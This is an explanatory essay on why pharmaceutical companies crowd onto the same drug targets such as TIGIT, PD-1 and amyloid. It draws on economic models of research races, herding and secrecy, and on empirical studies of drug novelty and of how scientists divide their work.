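Zhang and colleagues searched two public registries for every cancer trial of a TIGIT inhibitor between May 2016 and September 2025. They found 21 companies testing 30 drugs in 220 trials, and put enrolment at nearly 49,000 patients and the cost at $3.1 billion to $3.6 billion. By November 2025, regulators had approved none of the 30 drugs, and companies had ended development of eight, whose trials accounted for nearly 15,000 of the patients. Domvanalimab's two phase 3 failures came after that date, so the count of terminated drugs is out of date.

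While a trial is recruiting, its registry entry gives the number of patients the sponsor plans to enrol. A trial that stops for futility may never reach that number, so a total patient count that includes planned numbers will be too high. Many of the patients also never took a TIGIT drug. In CITYSCAPE, 68 of the 135 patients received placebo with atezolizumab.

The cost is even less certain. The estimate works out at $63,000 to $73,000 per patient, but the average was about $133,000 in the earlier study of IGF-1R drugs by Jentzsch and colleagues, which shares two authors with the TIGIT study. At that price the TIGIT trials would have cost $6.5 billion. Neither total includes the hundreds of millions of dollars that companies paid one another for rights, though those payments did not use up any patients or laboratories.

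Companies would also have spent some of the money on similar trials without TIGIT. They nearly always gave TIGIT drugs together with a PD-1 or PD-L1 drug, and many wanted to test their PD-1 or PD-L1 drugs in new cancers anyway. Arcus, for example, tested its TIGIT drug, domvanalimab, with its own experimental PD-1 antibody, zimberelimab. Without domvanalimab, Arcus might have paid for a trial of zimberelimab alone or paired it with something else. The $3.1 billion to $3.6 billion is the cost of trials that included a TIGIT drug, so it overstates how much companies spent because of their bet on TIGIT.

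The avoidable part is smaller still, because somebody had to test the idea. It is better judged by how much work remained when the news turned bad. In July 2024 companies were still trying to fill 15,000 trial places, which would have cost about $1 billion at the study's average. Roche's most important trial had missed its first goal more than two years before, but its final survival result was still four months away. If companies had paused recruitment until that result came in November, they could have saved part of the money, and many of those patients could have joined trials of other treatments.

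## Economic models of why competitors choose the same research

A company that paused its TIGIT trials in July 2024 would have saved money if the drugs failed but fallen behind its rivals if they worked. Continuing could therefore make sense for each company even if fewer trials would have been better for patients. Economists have two main kinds of explanation for why competitors choose the same research. In one, companies race for a prize that goes mostly to the winner. In the other, they copy one another, either because they think their rivals know something they don't or because managers want to protect their careers.

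### Nine companies where four would do

Suppose the leading hypothesis about a disease has a 30% chance of being true, and many independent alternatives have a 10% chance each. If a hypothesis is true, each drug based on it has a 30% chance of working. The first working drug on any hypothesis is worth 1 to society, and further drugs on the same hypothesis add nothing. Companies whose drugs work on the same hypothesis split that value equally. Every project costs the same.

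A planner who controlled all the projects would compare what each one adds. The first project on the leading hypothesis adds 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. The second matters only if the first fails, so it adds 0.09 × 0.7, or 0.063, and each later project adds 70% as much as the one before. A project on an unused alternative adds 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.03. The planner would therefore put four projects on the leading hypothesis, because the fourth adds slightly more than 0.03 and the fifth adds only 0.022.

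A company deciding for itself looks at its expected share of the prize. If n companies work on the leading hypothesis, each can expect

0.3 × (1 − 0.7^n) / n.

| Projects on the leading hypothesis | What the last one adds | What each company can expect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 4 | 0.031 | 0.057 |
| 5 | 0.022 | 0.050 |
| 9 | 0.005 | 0.032 |
| 10 | 0.004 | 0.029 |

Companies keep joining until there are nine, because the ninth can still expect 0.032, more than the 0.03 it would get from an alternative. Only 0.005 of the 0.032 is new value, and the rest comes out of the other eight companies' shares.

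If there are only nine companies, all of them choose the leading hypothesis, and the expected value of their work is 0.29. The planner would put four on the leading hypothesis and five on alternatives, for an expected value of 0.38, so competition loses almost a quarter of the value. Putting four on the leading hypothesis is also best if society needs just one working drug, from any hypothesis. The chance of getting one is then 34%, compared with 29% when all nine work on the leading hypothesis.

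The companies in this game don't copy each other or misread the evidence. But the result depends on assuming that a second working drug is worthless to patients. Further drugs might have fewer side effects or bring prices down. If each were worth 30% as much as the first, and the companies' prize stayed the same, the planner would also want nine projects on the leader.

### Races with one winner

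Tandon (1983), in *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research*, reached a similar conclusion with a simple probability model. Some duplication is worthwhile when research is uncertain, because it raises the chance that somebody succeeds. But competing firms may duplicate too much, even if research costs are rising and firms can't capture all the benefits of their discoveries. When firms can discover different things, the industry may produce too much knowledge while each firm does less research than would be best.

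Tandon's model concerns the amount of research. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, fixed the number of firms at two and asked whether they choose projects that are too alike. Each firm picks a project on a line from 0 to 1. Projects near the middle are conventional, and those towards the ends are more unusual and cost more. The closer the two projects are, the more correlated their results. Society benefits only from the better of the two results, and the firm that produces it takes the whole reward.

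Suppose two companies each have a 30% chance of success in a race for a $1 billion prize, which they split if both succeed. Their projects are similar enough that both succeed 20% of the time, so at least one succeeds 40% of the time. If one company switches to an unrelated project with the same odds, both succeed only 9% of the time, and the chance that at least one does rises to 51%. Society gains $110 million on average. The company that switches gains $55 million, and its rival gains the other $55 million because it shares the prize less often. If the unrelated project costs an extra $80 million, the company won't switch, even though society would come out $30 million ahead.

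Dasgupta and Maskin proved that, under their assumptions, competing firms always choose projects that are too correlated. They called the conclusion tentative but also applied it to their own profession, writing that academics "work on projects which are far too similar!" They did not count independent confirmation of a discovery as wasteful duplication.

This result depends on the extra cost of unusual projects. Without it, both firms would gain from choosing projects as far apart as possible, which is also best for society. *Do Stronger Patents Lead to Faster Innovation?* (Das and Klein, 2020) cites an earlier model by Bhattacharya and Mookherjee in which competition produces the ideal degree of specialization, provided the firms are alike and not too averse to risk. Whether a race leads to crowding therefore depends partly on how much more unusual projects cost.

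### Hot problems and distant payoffs

In Dasgupta and Maskin's model, firms choose between methods of solving one problem. *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) studies the choice between problems. In their model, everyone knows what each problem is worth, and the number of researchers is fixed. There can be too many researchers on some problems and too few on others, but not too many overall.

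In the simplest example, one problem is worth 3 and another is worth 1. A researcher working alone has a 3/8 chance of solving whichever problem they choose, and two working on the same problem have a 1/2 chance. If there is only one period, the expected value is 1.5 whether both researchers work on the more valuable problem (1/2 × 3) or each works on a different one (3/8 × (3 + 1)).

With a second period, splitting up becomes better than crowding. If the researchers don't solve the valuable problem at first, they can still work on it later, so they have less reason to rush. Over the two periods, splitting up at the start is worth about 2.55 and crowding is worth 2.5. But a researcher who leaves the valuable problem to a rival lowers her own expected reward from 1.25 to about 0.90, so both researchers start on it.

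The difference in this example is only 2%. In a larger version of the model, where researchers stay on the problem they first choose, Hopenhayn and Squintani calculated that the best allocation can be worth up to about 20% more than the competitive one. They think the losses can be much larger when researchers move between problems. When one team solves a problem, the others working on it have to pay to start again elsewhere, and a researcher who joins a crowded problem ignores the added cost to the others. These calculations are illustrative, not measurements of any industry.

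Stronger patents wouldn't fix this crowding, because a patent gives rights to a solution and nobody owns the unsolved problem. Hopenhayn and Squintani suggest subsidizing less profitable lines of research instead. In the entry game above, raising the prize for the alternatives by about 70% would limit the leading hypothesis to four companies. But a funder would need to know the odds to set the right subsidy.

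Acemoglu (2012), in *Diversity and Technological Progress*, explains why competitors may also neglect technologies that pay off later. Carmakers spent decades improving petrol engines although many people expected demand for alternatives to grow. An improvement to the petrol engine earned money at once, but by the time electric cars became popular, someone else would probably have built on any early improvement and taken the profit.

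In Acemoglu's simplest version, one scientist divides her time between a technology in use now and one that may replace it in the next period. Suppose there is a 50% chance of replacement and an 80% chance that someone else will make whatever she invents 20% better. A success with the current technology is then worth 11 times as much to her as a success with the future one, but less than three times as much to society, because society also benefits from the later improvement. If her chance of success rises with the square root of the time she spends, she gives the future technology about 1% of her time, although 12% would be best for society.

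Differences between researchers can partly correct this. Some are better suited to the neglected technology, more optimistic about it or more interested in it than in money. Acemoglu finds that such variety can raise economic growth, although it won't bring research all the way to the best mix. Drug companies may have less of this variety than universities because investors expect them to pursue profit. University scientists have more freedom to pursue odd ideas, but they still have to persuade grant reviewers.

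Das and Klein model how two companies, as failures accumulate, choose between an established method with known odds and a new one that is either good for both or useless for both. Their example is Alzheimer's, where the established method raises acetylcholine and the new one attacks amyloid plaques directly. Each company can see the other's failures, unlike in models where companies hide dead ends.

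If the two companies are equally capable, they switch away from the new method at the right time. If one is weaker, it stays with the new method longer than it would if the two were maximizing their joint profit. When patents are strong, it stays even after the established method would be its faster route to a breakthrough. Its failures also make the stronger company more pessimistic, so that company spends less time exploiting its advantage. Das and Klein find that patents of intermediate strength lead to the fastest breakthrough. In their model, the weaker company persists too long even though both companies know about every failure, so publishing failures need not end excessive persistence.

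### Copying without a race

Companies can also crowd together when there is no prize to race for. The investors in Bikhchandani and Sharma's emerging-market example were in an informational cascade. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) defines this as a situation in which a person who has seen what others did does best to follow them, regardless of her own information. Abhijit Banerjee published a similar model the same year.

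Suppose a target is equally likely to be good or bad, and each company runs a private study that gives the right answer 70% of the time. Companies decide in turn, and each sees earlier decisions but not the studies behind them. The first company follows its own study. If the second company's study disagrees with the first's, the evidence is balanced, and we assume the second company follows its own study too. If the first two both enter, the third can infer that both had favourable studies. Even if its own study is unfavourable, the evidence is two to one in favour, so it enters. The fourth company learns nothing from the third's decision, because the third would have entered regardless. The fourth is therefore in the same position as the third, and so is every later company.

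With these numbers, the crowd makes the wrong choice about 16% of the time. In a cascade, the choices of 21 companies can rest on just two studies. If the companies instead pooled their studies and went with the majority, they would be wrong less than 3% of the time.

That also makes the crowd fragile. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Exchange as Informational Cascades*, a set of Ohio State University lecture notes on the model, explains that a little new public information can radically change behaviour. In the example, one unfavourable public study of the same quality would make the next company act on its own data again.

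Cascades happen among people who only want to make the right choice. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) showed that managers may also copy each other because they want others to think well of them. A manager can ignore good private information and make the same investment as her peers because doing so is sensible for her career, even though it is bad for society.

In their model, nobody can directly observe which managers are good forecasters. Good forecasters tend to receive the same signal, so a manager who disagrees with a colleague risks looking like a bad one. In *Herd Behavior and Investment*, a comment on the paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed that managers would herd even without this correlation, except in special cases. The theory therefore applies more widely, because it doesn't require good scientists to make the same mistakes.

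An executive may choose a drug she thinks is less likely to work if she would be blamed less for its failure. Suppose she thinks an unusual drug has a 12% chance of working and a conventional one has a 9% chance. If the conventional drug fails, she has a 10% chance of losing her job, but if the unusual one fails, she has a 50% chance. She will choose the conventional drug if losing her job would hurt her even a tenth as much as a success would help her. Devenow and Welch (1996) would class her with managers who "hide in the herd" to avoid scrutiny, rather than those who "ride the herd" to prove their quality.

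### Stronger competition can spread companies out

*The road not taken* (Letina, 2016) finds that less competition generally makes research less varied. In its model, several firms look for an innovation that only one of many possible approaches will deliver. All approaches are equally likely to be the right one, but some cost more to develop. Each firm can develop as many as it likes. There are no patents, so every firm that developed the right approach gets the innovation, and those firms then compete to sell it.

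Cheap approaches attract more firms than expensive ones, so a firm that chooses a cheap approach has more rivals to share the market with. If competition in the market intensifies, meaning that firms' profits fall, firms develop a wider variety of approaches and duplicate one another less.

A change to the entry game shows why this can happen. Suppose that when two drugs on the same hypothesis both work, price competition wipes out the profit on both. A company then earns the prize only if its drug is the sole success. With n companies on the leading hypothesis, each company's expected reward is 0.09 × 0.7^(n − 1), which equals the value the last project adds for society. Companies therefore stop entering at four, the number the planner would choose. Nine companies enter only when those that succeed can share the profit from a discovery instead of competing it away.

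Letina finds that having fewer firms, by contrast, can reduce both the variety and the duplication of research. In 1998 the US Department of Justice blocked a merger between Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman that would have cut the number of suppliers of military aircraft and electronics from three to two. One of its main concerns was that the Department of Defense would see fewer approaches to innovation.

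*Competition and Sequential Research and Development* (2025) lists Letina's model among several in which more competition can raise diversity and reduce duplication rather than cause herding. But Letina also shows that firms in a large class of markets still invest in too few approaches, and recommends subsidies for expensive projects with high potential payoffs. Duplication also has a benefit in Letina's model, because customers pay less when several firms have the innovation.

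The models conflict mainly because they assume different things about what happens when two firms succeed. Dasgupta and Maskin give the whole reward to the winner, whose profit doesn't shrink when the loser comes close. In Letina's model, firms that make the same discovery reduce one another's profits. Drug companies are somewhere in between. Patents usually protect a molecule without stopping rivals from developing a different molecule for the same target. As of 2016, the three PD-1 and PD-L1 drugs approved in the United States had not undercut one another on price.

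### Evidence on quality and novelty

The best evidence on how races affect scientific work comes from structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive with scores for how well each structure fits the experimental data. To estimate each project's potential, they predicted how many citations its structure would get, based on what scientists knew beforehand, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers on it.

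Hill and Stein compared projects at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th. The high-potential projects were 4 percentage points, or 60%, more likely to be in a race with another team. Scientists finished them more than two months faster, and the resulting structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

Hill and Stein tested whether structures of important proteins are lower in quality only because those proteins are harder to work with. They compared structural genomics groups, government-funded teams whose job is to deposit a wide variety of structures, with other scientists. The groups have less reason to race, because only about 20% of their structures ever appear in a journal, compared with more than 80% of other scientists' structures. Quality fell more steeply with potential among the other scientists, which suggests that difficulty isn't the whole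 explanation. In a survey experiment, researchers from several fields also expected to work faster and do fewer quality checks on a project they believed was competitive.

Later teams usually repaired the damage, but only by running new experiments. Hill and Stein estimate the cost at $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since 1971, assuming about $120,000 per structure, or $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion with a wider range of cost assumptions. This is good evidence that racing lowers the quality of work on popular problems, but it doesn't show that racing makes scientists choose the wrong problems.

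Drug pipelines provide more direct evidence about those choices. *Missing Novelty in Drug Development* (Krieger, Li and Papanikolaou, 2021) measured how chemically similar each new drug candidate was to earlier ones. More than 15% of candidates shared over 80% of their chemical substructures with an earlier candidate. The statins Mevacor and Zocor, for example, overlap by 82%.

Novel drugs were riskier but apparently more valuable. On average, a drug one standard deviation more novel was 24% less likely to win FDA approval, but its patents were worth an estimated 10% or so more. Companies filed these patents early in development, so the estimates already account for the chance of failure. If novel drugs are better investments on average, companies should want more of them.

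Krieger and colleagues tested whether a lack of money was keeping companies from developing novel drugs. In the 2000s, Medicare Part D expanded drug coverage for elderly people in the US. Companies gained more if their existing drugs for the elderly had many years of patent protection left. Those companies then developed more novel drugs, with no detectable increase in near-copies. The increase covered drugs for patients of all ages, including children, so the companies weren't just responding to new demand from the elderly. The response was strongest among public companies that had little cash beforehand.

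Krieger and colleagues conclude that companies avoid novel drugs because a failure could leave them needing expensive outside finance. A company can behave this way even without rivals, so not all similarity between pipelines comes from racing or copying. The finding also conflicts with another of Dasgupta and Maskin's results, that racing firms often take too much risk because only the best outcome wins. In drug development, fear of running short of money seems to outweigh that incentive.

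Rivals appear to make the problem worse. Frankel, Krieger and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation and Learning in R&D Investment*, traced which later drugs built on each candidate. Novel candidates led to more successor revenue than near-copies did, and most successor revenue came from drugs whose predecessors had failed. The Japanese company Sankyo, for instance, abandoned the first statin tested in animals, but Merck built on it and in 1987 won approval for the first statin on the market. Companies took fewer novel drugs into trials in crowded research areas, where a rival is more likely to profit from the results. The novel drugs approved in those areas earned even more relative to near-copies than they did elsewhere, which suggests that companies had been more selective about which ones to test.

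This pattern resembles Acemoglu's model, in which scientists neglect work that others will profit from. But crowded areas may differ in other ways. For example, they may attract companies because their biology is well understood, which would also favour near-copies. Frankel and colleagues studied only small-molecule drugs, so their results don't cover the antibodies against amyloid, PD-1 or TIGIT.

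### Explaining amyloid, PD-1 and TIGIT

The amyloid case fits best with a combination of career concerns and Dasgupta and Maskin's model, in which unusual projects are costly. Sharon Begley's industry source described amyloid as the safer choice for an executive's career. Working on something else was also harder, because reviewers were more difficult to persuade and the standard mice suited amyloid drugs. A cascade is a weaker explanation, because companies could see the genetic evidence themselves and didn't have to infer it from their rivals' decisions. A cascade should also have broken up after the public failures of 2012, although companies had scientific reasons to stay as well.

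PD-1 is the clearest case of companies splitting a prize. Most entered after learning that the target worked. If the leading hypothesis in the entry game is certain to be true, all else equal, the planner puts seven projects on it, but competitors keep entering until there are 33. A proven target therefore attracts a larger excess of companies than a doubtful one. Hopenhayn and Squintani's model also fits, because everyone could see that the area was valuable. It is harder to explain China, where more than 150 companies have run PD-1 or PD-L1 trials although prices are far lower. Some of them may have committed to their drugs before prices fell.

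The most likely explanation for the crowding around TIGIT is a race set off by shared public evidence, the CITYSCAPE results. But TIGIT trials began in 2016, four years before Roche presented those results, so the results can't explain the first entrants. Those entrants may have been looking for the next PD-1 or copying one another, and the registries don't show which.

The most useful observation would be how companies react when a rival picks a target without publishing any new data.

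| Explanation | Effect of a rival's entry on other companies | Another sign to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting a prize | They become less likely to enter | Forecasts of their own share fall as rivals join |
| Informational cascade | They become more likely to enter | Late entrants had discouraging data of their own |
| Protecting careers | They become more likely to enter | Managers with secure jobs copy less |
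| Costly outside finance | Little change | Extra cash leads them to novel targets |
| Shared public evidence | Little change | Entries cluster after publications |

Researchers can't simply count who followed whom, because a rival may have entered in response to news that everyone saw. They need entries whose timing had nothing to do with the science of the target, and the Medicare windfall may have produced some by giving certain companies money to try new targets. If other companies avoided those targets before the first entrants had any results, that would be evidence for a race, whereas following them would be evidence for copying.

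## When converging on one target is rational

The number of companies pursuing one target can be about right even if some of them joined by copying others. The right number depends on how much each extra project adds and what the same money could have done elsewhere. In the entry game, competitors put nine projects on the leading hypothesis and a planner would put only four, but under several realistic conditions the planner would want more than four.

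### Weak alternatives and strong genetics

In that game, the leading hypothesis had a 30% chance of being true and each alternative had 10%. If each alternative instead has a 2% chance, a project on one of them adds 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.006. The eighth project on the leading hypothesis adds 0.0074 and the ninth adds 0.0052, so the planner now puts eight projects on the leading hypothesis. If there are only nine companies and they all choose it, they lose about 0.3% of the achievable value, compared with almost a quarter before.

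Type 1 diabetes is a clear example. People with the disease make little or no insulin and die without it, so it made sense for companies to spend decades improving insulin instead of looking for a substitute. Most cases are harder to judge because few people have studied the alternatives. An estimate that an alternative has a 2% chance of working may then reflect neglect as much as evidence, and a few cheap studies could show whether it is too low.

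Human genetic evidence is one way to tell how far ahead a target is. *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024) matched 29,476 target-disease pairs against lists of genes linked to diseases. Drug programmes with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to get from phase 1 to the market as those without it. They were 3.7 times as likely when the evidence came from Mendelian diseases, which a fault in a single gene can cause. Only 4.8% of the pairs in trials had any genetic support.

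King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, had also found that clear genetic evidence more than doubles the chance of approval. Mendelian evidence also predicted later approvals. But most of these programmes didn't begin because of genetics, and the review *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* warns that the benefit of choosing targets on genetic evidence is still uncertain.

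Amyloid had the strongest kind of genetic support, which made it reasonable to back but did not make success likely. If a typical drug entering trials has a 10% chance of approval, multiplying that by 3.7 still leaves a 63% chance of failure. Minikel and colleagues also could not account for whether a mutation raises or lowers a gene's activity, because most of their data didn't record it. This matters for a drug like semagacestat, because the genetic evidence linked its target to the disease but was a reason not to block that target.

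### Difficult molecules and proven targets

Developing several drugs for one target is worthwhile if each can fail for its own reasons. Companies abandoned dozens of drugs aimed at NS5B, an enzyme the hepatitis C virus needs to copy itself, often because of toxicity or viral resistance. One that succeeded, sofosbuvir, raised cure rates and shortened treatment. If each drug in the entry game had a 5% chance of working on a true hypothesis, instead of 30%, the planner would put 22 projects on the leading hypothesis. But if the drugs were so similar that they would all work or all fail, one would be enough.

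The planner also wants more projects on a target once somebody has proved that it works, because only the risks specific to each drug remain. PD-1 is an example. But the proof applies only to the disease in question. Semaglutide succeeded in diabetes and obesity but not in Alzheimer's.

Success rates can overstate how much a proven target improves a drug's odds. A target counts as proven once one of its drugs wins approval, so its record always includes at least one success. Suppose there are many targets with three drugs each, and every drug has the same 10% chance of approval. Targets with at least one approval will have an average success rate of 37% and the rest will have a rate of zero, even though no target is better than any other. Conter and Ion avoided this bias by comparing each drug only with the other drugs on its target, so their result is better evidence that the choice of target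 matters.

Few companies wait for the first drug in a class to be approved before developing their own. RAPS reports figures from the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development on drug classes whose first member won US approval between 2005 and 2011. By the time of that approval, 90% of the later drugs had reached phase 1 and 57% had reached phase 3. Tufts describes this as a risky race, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2015). Some of the followers may have seen good trial results from the leader, but most could not have based their decision to enter on an approved drug.

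### Whether later drugs are better

A later drug can be worth having because it is safer, cheaper or easier to take. The first GLP-1 drug, exenatide, required two injections a day when it reached the US market in 2005. Semaglutide, which followed in 2017, requires one a week.

Two conference studies suggest that such improvements are usually smaller than the first drug's benefit. *Do First-in-Class Drugs Offer Larger Incremental Health Gains Than Next-in-Class Drugs?* (2016) found that the first drug in a class tends to improve more on the standard treatment of its time than later drugs do. *First to Launch, First to Falter?* (2024) compared 224 drug-disease pairs using quality-adjusted life years, which weight each year of life by the patient's health. Its preliminary results also favoured first-in-class drugs, though the estimates came from manufacturers and were missing for many drugs.

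These results don't mean that the first drug is usually the best. Suppose the first drug adds 1 healthy year compared with older treatment and the second adds 1.3. If the first drug has become standard treatment by the time the second arrives, the second adds only 0.3 years to what patients already had. The first drug therefore made the bigger difference, even though patients should prefer the second.

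Sales are a rough guide to which drug doctors choose. McKinsey's *Pharma's first-to-market advantage* examined 492 launches in 131 drug classes and found that the first drug led its class in fewer than half of them ten years after its launch. Sales also depend on marketing and price, and the analysis left out drugs that sold poorly. Still, the result suggests that stopping after the first success would often have deprived doctors of a drug they came to prefer. In most classes, a few later drugs would probably have been enough to provide one.

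### Shared tools and urgent problems

The first companies to work on a target develop tests, animal models and trial methods that make later projects cheaper. A company with a new cholesterol drug can use a standard blood test to see within weeks whether the drug lowers LDL. In the entry game, if projects on the leading hypothesis cost half as much as the others, the planner would put six projects on it instead of four. But shared tools can mislead everyone at once, as the standard Alzheimer's mice may have done. Funding tools suited to other hypotheses might have achieved more than funding another amyloid drug.

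Urgency can also make it rational to converge on one target. In 2020 most of the leading COVID-19 vaccine developers targeted the virus's spike protein, which research on related coronaviruses had already singled out. Looking for a better target first could have delayed the vaccines by months. The developers did use different technologies, with some vaccines using messenger RNA, some a harmless virus and others the protein itself. But because the vaccines shared a target, variants with altered spikes later weakened the protection from all of them.

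### How scientists divide their work without a planner

Philosophers of science have asked how a research community can divide its effort among competing methods when nobody is in charge. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They agree that one method is more likely to work than another, so they all use it. Each choice is sensible, but if only the other method works, nobody finds the structure.

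In one version of the model, a method's chance of success with n people is p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is its chance with unlimited people and k sets how quickly the chance approaches p as people are added. Suppose there are 20 chemists and two methods, only one of which can succeed. Let k be 0.2, and let p be 60% for the better method and 30% for the other.

| How the chemists choose | Better method | Other method | Chance of success |
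|---|---|---|---|
| Each uses the method most likely to work | 20 | 0 | 59% |
| Each tries to win a prize | 15 | 5 | 76% |
| A planner assigns them | 12 | 8 | 79% |

If everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning the prize, some chemists will choose the less crowded method. More of them will still choose the better method than a planner would assign to it, as with companies in the entry game, but their ambition still produces a division close to the best one. With four chemists or fewer, everyone should use the better method, because it isn't crowded yet.

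Kitcher acknowledges that ambition sometimes fails to draw researchers away from the favoured method. If the alternative needs many people before it produces anything, one chemist who switches to it achieves little, so a large community can get stuck on the favourite. He suggests that a laboratory head could solve this by moving a whole team to the alternative.

Weisberg (2010), in *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor*, objects that such models require every scientist to know what all the others are doing. Kitcher answers that the precise probabilities stand in for scientists' rough sense that a method has too many or too few people. That is plausible in a small field, but much less so in drug development, where companies hide their early projects. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, add that most research is not a race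 to a single answer. In their simulation of scientists exploring many approaches of unknown value, those who followed others did worse than those who ignored them, and those who avoided approaches others had tried did best.

*The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (Strevens, 2003) explains why science gives nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. Under this rule, scientists have to consider their chance of finishing first as well as the project's chance of success, so some avoid the most popular project. Strevens argues that the rule works especially well when a second success adds little. It suits the search for a molecule's structure better than the search for a drug, because a second drug can help patients who do badly on the first.

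One objection is that the first person to make a discovery doesn't always get the credit. Rubin and Schneider, in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, point out that scientists usually credit whoever they hear about first, which favours people with good connections. Grete Hermann found a flaw in a famous proof in quantum mechanics in 1935, but John Bell got the credit after finding it independently about 30 years later. When credit depends on connections, it may no longer steer scientists towards the projects that need them.

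Scientists who come second also lose less than the rule implies. Hill and Stein analysed more than 1,600 races to publish protein structures, and Kellogg Insight (2025) reports that the losers' papers received 21% fewer citations than the winners' and were only 2.6% less likely to be published. Two evenly matched teams could therefore each expect about 90% of a winner's citations, instead of 50% if the winner took everything. That gives scientists much less reason to avoid a crowded problem.

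Kevin Zollman found that slowing down communication can also preserve variety. His 2010 paper discusses stomach ulcers. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living in the stomach. He used a stain that shows the relevant species poorly, but his study was so influential that for over 20 years most researchers stopped looking for a bacterial cause. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren later won a Nobel Prize for showing that bacteria cause most ulcers.

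In Zollman's simulations, scientists choose between two treatments, see their own results and their contacts' results, and switch to whichever treatment looks better. If everyone sees all the results, a run of bad luck can make the whole group abandon the better treatment, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. Groups whose members have fewer contacts find the better treatment more often, but more slowly. Weisberg reports that among groups of ten that got the right answer, the fully connected ones did so about five times faster.

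Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor found in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) that limiting communication helps only on very hard problems, with few researchers, little data at a time and treatments that are almost equally good. In Zollman's model, the treatments worked 50% and 50.1% of the time. A real trial would need about 4 million patients per group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference, but fewer than 400 if the rates were 50% and 60%. When the difference is easy to detect, limiting communication only slows everyone down. Wu and O'Connor warn in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (2022) that other ways of keeping scientists' views diverse can also delay agreement on a good theory. Paying a few groups to keep testing an unpopular idea preserves diversity without hiding anyone's results.

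### A test for statins and GLP-1 drugs

A company can test whether it is imitating its rivals by writing the case for its project without mentioning which targets they have chosen. It can cite their published results as evidence, but not the fact that they are working on the target. The table applies this test to a company that wants to start developing a new statin in 1988, a year after the first one reached the US market, and to one that wants to start in 2009.

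| Question | 1988 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| What is the evidence for the target? | A trial of an older drug had shown that lowering cholesterol prevents heart attacks | Large trials had shown that statins save lives |
| What could another drug add? | A stronger or safer statin | Little, with strong statins and cheap generics on sale |
| How good are the alternatives? | Older cholesterol drugs were weaker or hard to take | Genetics had pointed to PCSK9, a new target for lowering LDL |

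The 1988 project passes. Atorvastatin, which reached the market in the 1990s, lowered LDL more than earlier statins. The 2009 project fails, even though the evidence for the target was much stronger by then, because another statin would have added little and PCSK9 was a good alternative.

There is more than enough evidence that GLP-1 is a good target for obesity drugs. But so many of these drugs are already in development that a new one needs a specific advantage, such as fewer side effects or a much lower price, and a plan to show it in a direct comparison with the best existing drug.

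## Sharing failed results among competitors

A company can't use rivals' results it never hears about, and it is least likely to hear about failures. Suppose two companies are working on the same target and one discovers that the target is useless. Both could move to another project worth $100 million to whoever finishes first. If the company announces its failure, both switch at once with equal chances of winning, so each can expect $50 million. If it says nothing, its rival keeps working on the useless target, and the head start might raise the company's chance of winning to 70%. Staying silent would then raise its expected winnings by $20 million. The rival's expected winnings would fall by the same amount, and it would also waste whatever it kept spending on the useless target.

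### A model of hidden dead ends

*The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, 2013) models this incentive. Two companies, one of which gets results faster than the other, start on a risky line of research. The first to succeed wins a large prize, but the line may be a dead end that yields nothing. Either company can move to a safe line, which has a smaller but certain prize for whoever finishes first. Everyone sees a success, because the winner patents it. But a company that reaches a dead end is the only one that knows, and neither company can see which line the other is working on.

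If two competing companies shared all their results, both would stay on the risky line of research until one of them had an answer, and then both would move to the safe line. Without sharing, a company that finds a dead end switches to the safe line without telling its rival, which keeps working on the risky one. In Akcigit and Liu's numerical example, the rival wastes another 10 or 11 months on average.

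Secrecy can also make a company give up on good research. If it hears nothing from its rival, it can't tell whether the rival is still looking or has found a dead end and left. The longer the silence lasts, the more likely a dead end becomes. Suppose a company starts with confidence µ that the risky line is good, and its rival gets results at rate λ. If the company has found nothing itself, its confidence after time t is

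µ / (1 + (1 − µ)λt).

In the example, µ is one in six and the faster company's rate is 6.5% a month. After 36 months of silence, the slower company's confidence has fallen from 17% to 6%, and it switches to the safe line. The faster company learns less from its rival's silence and does not switch.

When the companies keep failed results secret, they spend an average of $499 million on the risky line for each successful drug, compared with $382 million when they share them. Secrecy loses them 12 to 13% of the profit they could have made together, nearly all of it from repeating dead ends. These figures leave out the harm to patients of waiting longer for a drug.

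Akcigit and Liu took their success rate, costs and profits from industry data, but their result depends more on the structure of the model. In the model, a dead end for one company is always a dead end for the other. This exaggerates the value of sharing, because many drugs fail for reasons specific to the molecule. The companies also learn nothing directly about each other's failures, which is fairly accurate for laboratory research, but the numbers come from clinical trials, where companies often announce failures. The model may also understate the value of sharing, because it has only two companies, and a larger group could repeat the same dead end many times.

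The loss hardly depends on how valuable the safe line is. Even if that line would earn only $1 in profit, secrecy costs $19.3 million, because a company that would lose a few cents by disclosing stays silent. Any small reason to disclose, such as pressure from investors, would therefore be enough to end the secrecy.

Akcigit and Liu suggest paying companies to reveal dead ends. Companies would find it hard to sell this information to each other, because a buyer has to see it to judge it and then has no reason to pay. Both companies therefore deposit money with a mediator. The first to prove that the risky line of research is a dead end collects its rival's deposit, and both move to the safe line. The payment has to be large enough that a company would rather report at once than wait or leave without reporting. Both companies must also expect to gain by joining.

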